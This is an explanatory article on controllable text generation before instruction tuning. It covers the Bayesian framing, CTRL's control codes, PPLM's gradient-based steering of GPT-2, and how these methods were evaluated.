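# Controllable text generation before instruction tuning: the methods, how they were evaluated, and why they did not carry over to chat models

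## What it means to control an attribute of generated text

Controllable text generation is the task of producing text that has a chosen property, such as positive sentiment or a given topic, and still reads as a natural continuation of the preceding text. Researchers call the property an attribute. Most of the methods date from about 2017 to 2022, when language models could write fluent paragraphs but gave users little control over the result.

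An attribute can be almost any property of a text. Zhang et al. (2022), in *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models*, list sentiment, topic and keywords, as well as the writer's age or gender, verse forms, the order of events in a story and the contents of a table that the text has to report. In practice, researchers worked on far fewer. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reviewed 110 papers that proposed a new model or control method and found that sentiment, topic and required keywords were the most common targets. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, also include avoiding toxic language among the standard tests.

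### From a prompt to a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019 on which researchers tried out most of these methods, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given a prompt, the network computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits u into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

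T is the temperature, a setting the user picks. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after the prompt "The potato" the logits are 3 for "is", 2 for "chip" and 0 for "orbit". At T = 1 the probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. At T = 0.5 they are about 88, 12 and 0.2 percent, so lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely token. The program picks one token, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again on the longer text.

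Since the model gives a probability for each next token, it also gives one for any whole text x made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, by the chain rule:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A language model can generate text by searching for the continuation with the highest total probability, or by drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried both on GPT-2 with a news story about unicorns in the Andes. The search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, and random drawing produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Random drawing fails because the tail of the distribution contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely in a given place but together hold enough probability that a bad one soon turns up. The model then has to continue from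 it.

The usual solution is to exclude the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, so it keeps more tokens when many are plausible. With a threshold of 0.9, the toy example drops "orbit" and rescales "is" and "chip" to 73 and 27 percent. So fluency depends on changing the model's probabilities even when no attribute is being controlled. Decoding-time control methods, which change how the model generates text but not its weights, add a second kind of change to this one.

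### Base models and instruction-tuned models

GPT-2 is a base model, trained only to predict the next token. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, which it gathered by following links that Reddit users had rated well. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes the model as "chameleon-like" because its continuations take on the style and subject of the prompt.

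A base model can do a task if someone can write the task as text to continue. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) got GPT-2 to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after each one, because on the web a summary tends to follow those letters. Without this hint, the average score for overlap with human-written summaries fell from 21.4 to 15.0. Even with it, the summaries scored only slightly higher than three sentences taken at random from the article. For translation, the prompt was a list of English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, with the last French version left for the model to fill in.

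A plain request works badly because the model continues it like any other text, and on a web page the text after a request often doesn't fulfil it. The problem persisted in GPT-3, a successor with 175 billion parameters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 returned three more story assignments. To a question about a piece of code, it returned four multiple-choice options. These examples don't measure how often the problem occurs, because Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate it. They did not select among the outputs, however, and they note that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions*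 (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests and good responses to them. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on example answers that people wrote and on people's rankings of the model's outputs. The tuned model still computes logits and draws tokens, but the likely continuation of a request is now a response to it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) puts this further training at less than 2 percent of the compute and data of the original training, and suggests that it mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already had.

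Later comparisons fit that reading. Base and instruction-tuned models differ mainly in how they have to be prompted. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that with eight worked examples in the prompt, the base version of the large Chinese model Kimi-K2 solved 97.9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 95.8 percent for the instruction-tuned version. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also gave its base models worked examples, three in this case, on the ground that base models do not reliably follow an instruction alone.

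### The goal as a probability

Someone who wanted cheerful text from GPT-2 in 2019 could not reliably get it by asking. Researchers framed the problem in terms of probability. The base model supplies p(x), the probability of a text x after the prompt. The user wants a sample from p(x | a), the distribution of texts given that they have the attribute a.

There are two ways to write the probability that a text is x and has the attribute as well. One is p(x) · p(a | x), the probability of the text times the probability that this text has the attribute. The other is p(a) · p(x | a). Setting them equal and dividing by p(a) gives Bayes' rule:

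p(x | a) = p(x) · p(a | x) / p(a)

The denominator p(a) is the share of all the model's texts that have the attribute. It is the same for every x, so it does not affect which texts are more likely than which others, and one can leave it out:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The first factor keeps the text fluent, and the second favours text that has the attribute. In practice, the second factor comes from an attribute classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text has the attribute.

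Suppose "The potato" has only three possible continuations: a neutral one about the harvest with probability 0.6, a complaint with 0.3 and a line of praise with 0.1. A classifier for positive sentiment gives them 0.2, 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.12, 0.015 and 0.09, which rescale to 53, 7 and 40 percent. Praise rises from 10 to 40 percent, but the harvest is still the most likely continuation. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that any single text will have the attribute. Models that learn p(x | a) from data don't either, since, as the survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) notes, they put no hard constraint on the output. Users usually wanted stronger control, so several methods raise the classifier's probability to a power. With the power 3, praise reaches 94 percent. With the power 0, the classifier has no effect and the original p(x) returns. A higher power makes the attribute more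 likely but gives fluency less weight, and every method in the field has to balance the two.

A very simple way to sample from p(x | a) is to generate many texts and discard those that lack the attribute. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) describes this kind of filtering as the typical procedure. It also points out a weakness of all methods that use a classifier, which is that they have to estimate p(a | x) from labelled data that may look quite unlike the text the model produces. Filtering is also wasteful, because it takes an average of 1 / p(a) drafts to get one text with the attribute. When Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, had people judge unsteered GPT-2 outputs against seven topics, 11.1 percent were on the intended topic, or about one in nine drafts. For an attribute that one text in ten thousand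 has, filtering would take about ten thousand drafts per usable text, which is impractical.

It would be cheaper to steer while the text is being written. Bayes' rule holds for each next token too:

p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · p(a | x₁ … xₜ)

The first factor is the ordinary output of the language model. The second is the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute, given only its beginning. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) explains that computing this probability exactly requires summing over every possible continuation. With 20 tokens left and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, continuations. Every method that steers token by token therefore has to approximate this sum.

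### Two families of methods

The methods differ in which side of the formula they work on. One family learns p(x | a) directly. The developers collect labelled text, put the label in front of each text and train the model to predict the next token as usual, so that it learns what kind of text follows which label. The best-known example is CTRL (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), a model with 1.63 billion parameters. OpenAI had suggested the same idea for GPT-2 a few months earlier, using Amazon reviews and their star ratings. Generation then needs no extra computation, but the developers have to fix the list of labels before training, and adding an attribute requires more labelled data and more training of a large model.

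The other family of methods leaves p(x) unchanged and supplies p(a | x) separately. Dathathri and colleagues combined a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 with classifiers of about a thousand parameters per attribute, or with a list of topic words, which needs no training. *FUDGE*, a 2021 method, uses a classifier that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute. Adding an attribute then requires only a new classifier. But the classifier has to make predictions about text that has not been written yet, and Weng and colleagues think it is hard to train a classifier to do this reliably.

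The families overlap because Bayes' rule lets a model that has learned p(x | a) for several attributes work as a classifier. The survey *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (2022) points out that such a model can classify a text by comparing its probability under each label. Some later methods train a small model of this kind and use it to steer a large one. Lorandi and Belz call these methods "hybrid".

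### "The potato", three times

Dathathri and colleagues print several continuations of the prompt "The potato", and they give a good idea of what the field counted as success.

With no attribute specified, GPT-2 continues the prompt with text about potato and cauliflower being in season and a suggestion for garlic mash. Without a target attribute, the only standard is fluency, which human judges rated from 1 to 5. The unsteered model averaged about 3.6. Its outputs also serve as the baseline for control, since some of them have the intended attribute by chance. In the sentiment test, people found the intended sentiment in 19.3 percent of these outputs.

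With positive sentiment, the text becomes "The potato chip recipe you asked for!" and continues with how much the family loves making them. This counts as a success if the text is fluent and a classifier or human judge finds it positive, even though no recipe has appeared so far and the potato has become a potato chip. The topic could drift further. Under negative sentiment, the prompt "The chicken" became a passage about chickenpox and a bad flu season, which also counts as a success under these criteria.

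When the topic was set to science, the generated passage said that the potato "was once thought to have no health problems" but that recent reports had found harmful effects, and it mentioned researchers from Johns Hopkins University. The attribute here was a list of science words whose probability the method raised. The list includes "research" but not "health", which appeared by association. Judges then decided only whether the passage was about science, so it counted as a success whether or not the reports exist.

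### Asking in words

Instruction tuning lets users write the attribute they want into the prompt, whereas older methods limited them to attributes for which somebody had trained a label, built a classifier or compiled a word list. In their tests, Ashok and Póczos put "Continue the prompt and make the output have a positive sentiment" after the text to be continued. In the notation above, a can now be any description the user can think of, and "understandable by a five-year-old" needs no data set of its own. Users can also specify the attribute's strength this way. According to *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), the most common approach in interactive tools is now to state a level in the prompt, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. How well these instructions work still depends on the model. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*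 (2026) describes style instructions as steady in frontier models but diluted or inconsistent in small open ones.

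## Control codes and training on labelled text (2017 to 2019)

A model can learn p(x | a) directly if its training text is labelled with the attribute. In 2017, before GPT-2, two research groups tried this with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Both groups used film reviews, which are plentiful and often come with a score.

### Two forerunners in 2017

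Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, collected about a million film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and split them into 2.77 million sentences. Each sentence had six labels: its sentiment, its theme, its length, whether a professional critic wrote it, whether it was personal and whether it was descriptive. None of this required manual labelling, because the scores and the reviewers' status came with the reviews and simple rules supplied the rest. A sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", and as descriptive if adjectives made up at least 35 percent of it. The network learned a vector of 20 numbers for each label value. At each step, it received the previous word and the vectors for the sentence's six labels.

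When Ficler and Goldberg asked for personal sentences, all of the output contained "I" or "my". When they asked for descriptive ones, 85.7 percent passed the adjective test. These scores use the same rules that produced the training labels, so they show that the network learned the rules, but not that a reader would notice the style. Human judges, deciding by majority vote, identified the "professional" sentence in 72.1 percent of pairs and the positive one in 86.3 percent of positive–negative pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Some of the sentiment errors may come from the labels, since every sentence was labelled with the score of its whole review.

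The labels also worked in combinations that the network had never seen. Ficler and Goldberg removed all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot from the training data, retrained the network and asked for that combination. Every generated sentence was personal and 82.4 percent were about the plot, compared with 97.8 percent about the plot for a network trained on all the data. Training a separate model for each combination would not have allowed this, and it leaves too little data for each model as the number of labels grows.

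Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, started from a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a sentence into a vector z and a generator network rebuilds the sentence from it. They gave the generator a second vector, c, with a slot for each attribute, and trained a classifier for each slot. The generator was then trained to write sentences from which the classifier could recover the value in c. Picking a single word blocks the gradient used to adjust the generator's weights, so they gave the classifier the generator's probabilities for all words instead, and lowered the temperature during training until these came close to a single choice. They also required the encoder to recover z from the generated sentence, so that changing the sentiment would not change the rest of the sentence's content. With z fixed, switching the sentiment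 turned "the film is strictly routine!" into "the film is full of imagination."

With a separate classifier for each attribute, no training sentence has to be labelled for every attribute. Hu and colleagues had no corpus labelled for both sentiment and tense, and taught the model tense from a list of 5,250 words and phrases. For sentiment, accuracy was 85.1 percent with 2,837 labelled sentences and 70.7 percent with 250, as measured by another classifier that was about 90 percent accurate on human-written sentences. But the generated sentences had at most 15 words, and Ficler and Goldberg doubted that the approach would scale.

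### How CTRL works

In 2019, Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce built CTRL, which is closer to Ficler and Goldberg's simpler design but at a much larger scale. It is a transformer, like GPT-2, and was the largest publicly released language model at the time. It was trained on 140 gigabytes of text for about two weeks, using 256 cores of Google's TPU chips.

In CTRL the label is simply a word, called a control code. Keskar and colleagues cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, each from a single source, and put the code for that source in front as the first token. A sequence from the middle of a Wikipedia article therefore starts with the code "Wikipedia", just as the opening of the article does. Training then minimises the loss

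L = − Σₖ Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, cₖ)

where k runs over the sequences, i over the tokens within a sequence, and cₖ is the sequence's code. Without cₖ, this is the ordinary loss of a language model. Each term is a penalty for the token that really came next: about 0.7 if the model had given it a probability of 0.5, and 2.3 if it had given it 0.1.

The loss contains no term for style or sentiment, so the model learns to use a code only as far as the code helps it predict the next token. A sentiment code may help only a little, since most words in a review are the same whether or not the reviewer liked the film. Ficler and Goldberg had tested their network on real sentences with one label wrong and measured the perplexity, which is higher when the model gives a text lower probability. A wrong label for personal voice raised it from 23.3 to 27.5, but swapping positive for negative sentiment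 raised it only to 24.3.

A code for a whole source gives the model much more information. Keskar and colleagues show the model continuing the prompt "A knife" under two codes. Under "Horror", the knife comes through a hole and someone screams. Under "Reviews", the knife "is a tool and this one does the job well", and the review gives it four stars. The prompt "My neighbor is" leads to a complaint about a jerk under "Relationships" and to a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under "Legal".

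### Codes from the structure of the data

CTRL's 140 gigabytes of training text were too much to label by hand, so its roughly fifty control codes use information that was already attached to the text, mostly the website or forum it came from. Many of the codes stand for subreddits, the topical forums on Reddit.

| Code | Source of the text | What the user can add |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | English Wikipedia | nothing |
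| Reviews | Amazon product reviews | "Rating:" and a value from 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Horror | the subreddit r/nosleep | "Title:" or "Text:" |
| Legal | the subreddit r/legaladvice | "Title:" or "Text:" |
| Links | web pages from an open corpus | all or part of a web address |

Additions to a control code narrow the output further. CTRL has no general code for positive sentiment, so a user who wants positive text has to write "Reviews Rating: 5.0", because customers' star ratings were the only sentiment labels in the data.

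Web addresses were the most flexible codes, since they often contain a date, a section of the site and a few words of the headline. They work even if the page doesn't exist. Keskar and colleagues made up CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. For 2007 the model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, for 2014 about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and for 2018 about Donald Trump and Theresa May. The details are unreliable. The 2007 address was dated September, after Blair had left office, and the 2018 story describes a first meeting between Trump and May, who had met in January 2017.

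Two other codes trigger tasks. Given "Questions" and "Q: What is the capital of India?", CTRL generates "New Delhi", followed by more questions and answers about India. After "Translation", the user writes "English:", a sentence and "French:", and the model generates the French translation. GPT-2 needed a list of example translations in its prompt to do this. CTRL was trained on the template, so the name of the task was enough. This is close to prompting a chat model, since the user names a task and supplies the material, but the user must keep to the template and cannot describe a new task in other words. Keskar and colleagues argued that adding task data need not harm a model's general abilities, though they reported no scores for either task.

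Keskar and colleagues also mixed control codes. When they put the translation template after the code "Diet", CTRL produced alternating English and German sentences about losing ten kilograms. These sentences followed from one another, unlike those CTRL produced under "Translation" alone. Keskar and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, in which the translation corpus consisted of shuffled single lines and the diet forum contained connected posts.

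Random sampling was also a problem for answering questions. Asked for the capital of Australia, the model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Sydney and Melbourne, so a random draw will sometimes be wrong. Always taking the most probable token avoids this but tends to produce repetitive loops. Keskar and colleagues took the most probable token nearly every time, after dividing the logit of every token already used by about 1.2. In the earlier example with logits of 3, 2 and 0 for "is", "chip" and "orbit", if "is" had already appeared, its logit would fall to 2.5 and its probability from 70.5 to 59 percent.

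### Tracing a text back to its source

CTRL can also work as a classifier and estimate where a text is likely to come from. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

Here p(c) is the prior probability of the source, before anyone has seen the text. Keskar and colleagues rank the sources by this product and call the method source attribution.

The choice of prior can change which source ranks first. Suppose the only sources are "Conspiracy", "Wikipedia" and "Science", and a sentence is four times as probable under "Conspiracy" as under "Wikipedia", and twice as probable under "Science" as under "Wikipedia". With equal priors, "Conspiracy" gets 57 percent, "Science" 29 and "Wikipedia" 14. If the priors instead follow the amount of training text, with 2 percent for "Conspiracy", 90 for "Wikipedia" and 8 for "Science", then "Wikipedia" gets 79 percent even though the sentence is least probable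 under it. Keskar and colleagues ran into this problem and gave all sources the same prior, so their rankings depend on p(x | c) alone.

For "Global warming is a lie." the top three sources were r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Without the full stop, r/conspiracy dropped out and the top three were r/eli5, where people ask for simple explanations, then r/science and r/unpopularopinion. The full stop is a token, so it adds a factor to p(x | c), the probability that the sentence ends at that point. This factor can reorder the list if sentences in one forum tend to stop after "lie" and those in another tend to go on. "Global warming is a real phenomenon", also without a full stop, had the same top two sources as the opposite claim, r/eli5 and r/science.

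The ranking measures how closely a text resembles each source in wording and punctuation. Keskar and colleagues say it does not measure truth, and competing claims often occur in the same forums. Their evidence that the method works consists of examples, some of them convincing. It attributes the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet to Project Gutenberg, the library of free books, and a sentence about a landlord suing for rent to r/legaladvice. They do not report how often it finds the right source for texts of known origin.

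### Scores from competitors

Keskar and colleagues show samples of what CTRL writes under various codes but don't report how often the text has the intended attribute, so the first figures came from researchers proposing rival methods. Dathathri and colleagues found that CTRL controlled topic and sentiment about as well as their own method. They had only 15 CTRL texts for each sentiment, because near-greedy decoding gives one text per prompt. Their prompts were short openings, such as "The chicken", that could easily begin a review.

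Longer prompts gave a different result. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) used 50 openings of book chapters, each at least 150 characters long, and had people rate the tone of the continuations from 1 to 5. Texts under CTRL's five-star code averaged 2.86 and those under the one-star code 2.90. The difference is not meaningful with so few prompts, but a working control should have made the five-star average much higher. The codes did have an unintended effect, which was to make the texts read more like Amazon reviews. Judges thought that 29 percent of the five-star texts and 32 percent of the one-star texts resembled such reviews, compared with 8 percent for GPT-2. Bias against a rival model is unlikely to explain these results, because Keskar and two other members of the CTRL team co-wrote the paper.

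*DExperts* (2021), which proposes another rival method, reports a larger test with prompts from ordinary web pages. On 5,000 neutral prompts, which GPT-2 continued positively half the time, CTRL's five-star code produced 62 percent positive texts and its one-star code 38 percent, according to a classifier. The codes were much weaker when the prompt favoured the opposite sentiment. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the five-star code produced only 19 percent positive texts. *DExperts* attributes this to CTRL having learned sentiment from Amazon reviews, which does not carry over to other kinds of text. Because "Rating: 5.0" only ever appeared in front of reviews, the training loss did not require the model to separate positive sentiment from the other features of a product review.

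### The limits of fixed codes

Tying each code to a source therefore made CTRL's training text easy to label but the model hard to control. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) makes the same complaint about sentiment, because someone may want positive text that is not a review and CTRL has no code for it. Krause and colleagues tried to make one by writing "Books Rating:" in front of the prompt. The high and low ratings then usually gave identical text for several sentences, with no noticeable difference in mood. Their own smaller models, trained on labelled film reviews, tended to turn the book openings into film reviews.

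A user who chose a control code for its style would also get the attitudes of its source. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) gave CTRL thousands of sentence openings from Wikipedia under different codes and used a classifier to judge whether the continuations showed positive or negative regard for the people in them. For African Americans, the share with negative regard was 25 percent under "Wikipedia" and 34 percent under "Opinion", the code for a debating forum. For European Americans, it rose by almost as much, from 25 to 33 percent. In texts about women, the share with positive regard fell from 29 to 16 percent.

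The fixed list of codes also leaves out some topics. Dathathri and colleagues found no codes for two of their seven topics, the military and space. A user can type a new word in the code's place, but the model hasn't learned to use that word as a code. When Krause and colleagues tried "History" with the prompt "In a shocking finding", CTRL wrote about why people need to eat every day and then began repeating "Eat Eat Eat". Keskar and colleagues suggested finer codes, for example from the section headings of Wikipedia articles, but the longer list would still be fixed in advance.

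Codes are also a poor way to specify what a text should *not* contain. Choosing "Science" avoids the conspiracy forum, but r/science also has rude comments, and no code in CTRL stands for text without insults. Krause and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and *DExperts* overstates it by describing training methods in general as able to steer towards an attribute but not away from one. Developers can label text as toxic or harmless and then always ask for the harmless kind, and some later returned to this idea by putting quality tags in pretraining data. This requires labelling the content of each text, which CTRL avoided because its codes recorded only where a text came from.

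## Steering with the gradients of an attribute classifier (2019)

Three months after CTRL, Dathathri and colleagues, most of them at Uber AI, published the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which uses a small attribute model to steer GPT-2 without retraining it. Earlier researchers had steered trained models by favouring certain words, and the problems they encountered help explain PPLM's design.

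### Adding weight to keywords

Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, built a poetry generator with sliders for features such as sentiment, alliteration and cursing. While searching for the next word w of a line, the program gives each candidate a score:

score(w) = score of the line so far + log p(w) + Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(w)

Here fᵢ(w) is the amount of feature i in the word, for example 1 if the word is on a list and 0 if not, and λᵢ is the weight of that feature. A word the user asked for gets a weight of 5, which has the same effect as multiplying its probability by e⁵, or about 148. A banned word gets −5. Researchers call this weighted decoding.

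See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, tried weighted decoding on a chatbot and found that it works only for attributes that can be defined word by word. To get more questions, they raised the weight of question words and the question mark, and the chatbot produced replies such as "Who? When? How?" A negative weight also suppressed harmless statements that contain a question word, like "I'm learning how to knit". When they favoured words related to the other speaker's last message, a question about coffee led to a reply that ended in a list of drinks. Training the chatbot on labelled replies gave mostly well-formed text, but for some attributes the model hardly learned what the label meant. Weighted decoding can always force the attribute into the text, but it may produce nonsense.

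### How PPLM chooses a token

PPLM intervenes earlier than weighted decoding, by changing the network's record of the text so far. For every token it has processed, a transformer stores two lists of numbers in each layer, a key and a value. When it processes the next token, each layer compares that token with the stored keys. The closer the match, the more the corresponding value contributes to the layer's output. The earlier text affects later tokens only through this cache of keys and values, H. Changing H therefore changes the continuation without changing the network's weights or the existing text.

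For each new token, the program goes through these steps:

1. It runs GPT-2 forward and uses the attribute model to compute log p(a | x).
2. It works backward through the network to find the gradient of log p(a | x) with respect to the cache. The gradient states, for every number in the cache, how fast log p(a | x) would rise if that number increased slightly.
3. It moves the cache a small step in that direction, and repeats the first three steps until it has made between 3 and 10 updates.
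4. It runs GPT-2 forward with the changed cache, gets a new probability for every token and draws one.

If ΔH is the total change to the cache, which starts at zero, each update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, with g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and α is the step size, usually between 0.01 and 0.03. With γ = 1, every step has the length α, however steep the slope. Ordinary training also follows gradients, but it uses them to change the network's weights permanently.

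For topics, Dathathri and colleagues made 3 updates per token and changed the cached keys and values of only the last five tokens. They also scaled each step by the largest gradient so far, which weakens the push where no topic word would fit. Without this scaling, the method would push toward a topic word at every position, when one or two in a passage are enough. For sentiment, they made 10 updates per token and changed the whole cache.

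### Two guards on fluency

Bayes' rule has two factors, and the update above increases only one of them. *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (Madotto, Molino and Liu, 2019) explains that optimising for positive sentiment alone can produce "great great great great great". An attribute classifier learns from real sentences, so its training doesn't determine its scores for strings that nobody would write, and a search for the highest score will find such strings. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) had already shown this effect with images, using gradients or evolutionary search to make pictures that looked like static to people but that a classifier labelled as a familiar object, such as a lion, with 99.99 percent confidence. Yosinski later worked on PPLM, which has two safeguards against this.

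One is a penalty on the distance between the changed next-token distribution p̃ and GPT-2's own distribution p. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σᵢ p̃(i) · log( p̃(i) / p(i) )

which is zero when the two are the same and grows as p̃ favours tokens that p makes unlikely. The program subtracts 0.01 times this number from log p(a | x) before taking the gradient, so the update balances the attribute against closeness to GPT-2.

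The other safeguard applies when the program draws the token. It samples from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions,

p(token i) ∝ p̃(i)^0.9 · p(i)^0.1

with an exponent between 0.8 and 0.95 on the changed distribution. At 1 the original model would have no say at this stage, and at 0 the steering would have no effect.

In the earlier example, GPT-2 continued "The potato" with "is", "chip" or "orbit" at 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. Suppose the topic is space and the updates change these to 50, 20 and 30 percent. The KL divergence is about 0.42, so the penalty is only 0.004, while log p(a | x) has risen by more than 2. Taking the geometric mean lowers "orbit" from 30 to 25 percent. Both corrections are mild here, and a large enough step size can outweigh them.

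Dathathri and colleagues show this with science texts about the potato that differ only in step size. At 0.001, the text is a plain description of the plant. At 0.01, it mentions researchers from Johns Hopkins University. At 0.05, the second sentence breaks down into repetitions of the word "experiment", and at 0.1 this happens almost at once. The safeguards probably fail here because GPT-2 gives a high probability to a word that has just occurred several times in a row, so the repetition is not far from the original model's distribution. The remedies were to stop steering after 20 tokens or to discard drafts with too few distinct word sequences.

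### A word list or a small classifier

The simpler of PPLM's two attribute models is a list of topic words, or "bag of words". The program adds up the probabilities of all listed words as the next token:

log p(a | x) = log Σᵢ p(wᵢ)

The list for space has 18 words, including "planet", "orbit" and "star". The formula contains only the next token, so it measures how likely that token is to be a space word, which is a rough substitute for the probability that the finished text will be about space. It also can't distinguish between a word's meanings. When Dathathri and colleagues combined the topic with the opening "The pizza", the generated text described a restaurant with "seating space with space to accommodate two additional space spaces".

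Common words also dominate the sum. The gradient of log Σᵢ p(wᵢ) weights each word by its share of the total, so if "sport" has a probability of 0.9 percent and three technical terms have 0.03 percent each, "sport" gets 91 percent of the weight. *PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) tested a list of this kind, with "sport" next to "classify", "representation" and "instance", and most of the generated texts were about sport. Giving the rarer words larger weights moved the output toward technical subjects.

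Sentiment is harder to capture in a word list, so PPLM uses a single-layer classifier for it. The classifier's input is the average of GPT-2's final-layer vectors over all tokens. Dathathri and colleagues trained it on sentences from film reviews, each labelled with one of five grades of sentiment. GPT-2 has already turned the text into useful numbers, so the classifier only has to learn how to weight them.

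To steer with the classifier, PPLM has to calculate how the choice of the next token would affect the classifier's output. But sampling a single token blocks the gradient, a problem Hu and colleagues also had in 2017. PPLM uses a similar solution, feeding the network a blend of all possible next tokens, weighted by probability. This is only an approximation, and it extends just one token ahead.

The classifier worked on openings that had nothing to do with films, such as "The country", although the continuations sometimes reflected its film-related training data. PPLM's positive continuation of "The food is awful" mentioned the music, the story and the magic, then praised a rock musical called "Avenged Sevenfold", which is actually the name of a metal band. CTRL similarly expressed positive sentiment in the form of product reviews. Human raters and an automatic classifier gave different estimates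 of how strongly PPLM controlled sentiment.

### The topic experiment

Dathathri and colleagues tested the word lists on seven topics: science, the military, law, computers, space, politics and religion. They used 20 neutral openings, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on", and generated three texts for each combination of topic and opening, or 420 texts per variant. Nine paid annotators compared the texts in pairs without knowing which method had produced them. Three annotators judged whether one, both or neither text in each pair was on topic, and the majority decided.

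PPLM's attribute model can steer the text during generation or rank finished drafts. The four variants used either, both or neither of these methods. In the variants with ranking, the program generated ten drafts and kept the three with the highest scores.

| Method | On topic | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 |
| GPT-2 with ranking | 15.8% | 3.68 |
| PPLM steering | 46.9% | 3.39 |
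| PPLM steering with ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 |
| CTRL | 50.0% | 3.63 |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 3.48 |

Steering accounts for nearly all of the gain. Ranking did little for plain GPT-2, and a shortage of on-topic drafts doesn't fully explain this. If one draft in nine is on topic, a perfect ranking that kept three drafts out of ten could raise the on-topic share to about a third. Ranking by the word-list score reached only half that share, so the score seems to be a poor measure of whether a finished text is on topic, even though its gradient steers well.

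Results varied widely by topic. With steering and ranking, 69 percent of the politics texts were on topic, compared with 27 percent of the military ones. Unsteered GPT-2 wrote about politics 20 percent of the time and about the military 4 percent, but these starting rates can't fully explain the gap, since the share of on-topic texts for computers rose from 8 to 64 percent.

CTRL's 50.0 percent covers only the five topics for which it had a code, with 20 texts each. PPLM scored 56.0 percent in direct comparisons on those topics, but with so few CTRL texts, the six-point difference could be chance. All of CTRL's texts under the code "Christianity" were about religion, but only a quarter of those under "Legal" were about law. Still, PPLM used only lists of words to match a model more than four times the size of the GPT-2 it steered.

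In an independent check, raters for *FUDGE* judged the original PPLM texts, without ranking. They found 45 percent on topic, close to the first result, and rated fluency at 4.05.

### Why keyword weighting did worse

In the weighted decoding baseline, Dathathri and colleagues multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11 and then sampled from the five most likely tokens. This raises a probability of 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent, which will often leave the word outside the top five, so the weighting has no effect. Topic words missing from the list are not weighted.

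Changing the cache in PPLM also raises the probability of words related to those on the list. In a science text that began "The issue focused on", the model wrote about a question that had puzzled philosophers before it reached "laws", the first word from the list. Dathathri and colleagues attribute PPLM's advantage to this effect. But keyword weighting did better on legal texts, getting 63 percent of them on topic compared with 41 percent for PPLM, and slightly better on military ones.

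A factor of 11 may have been too weak for a fair test. It corresponds to adding 2.4 to a word's logit, and when *FUDGE* tried several values on a list of fantasy words, adding 2 made no difference. Adding 4 worked, but adding 8 made the texts so repetitive that the score for distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.74 to 0.09. On the original seven topics, keyword weighting with 4 added to the logits reached 49 percent on topic, slightly more than PPLM, but its fluency score was only 2.50.

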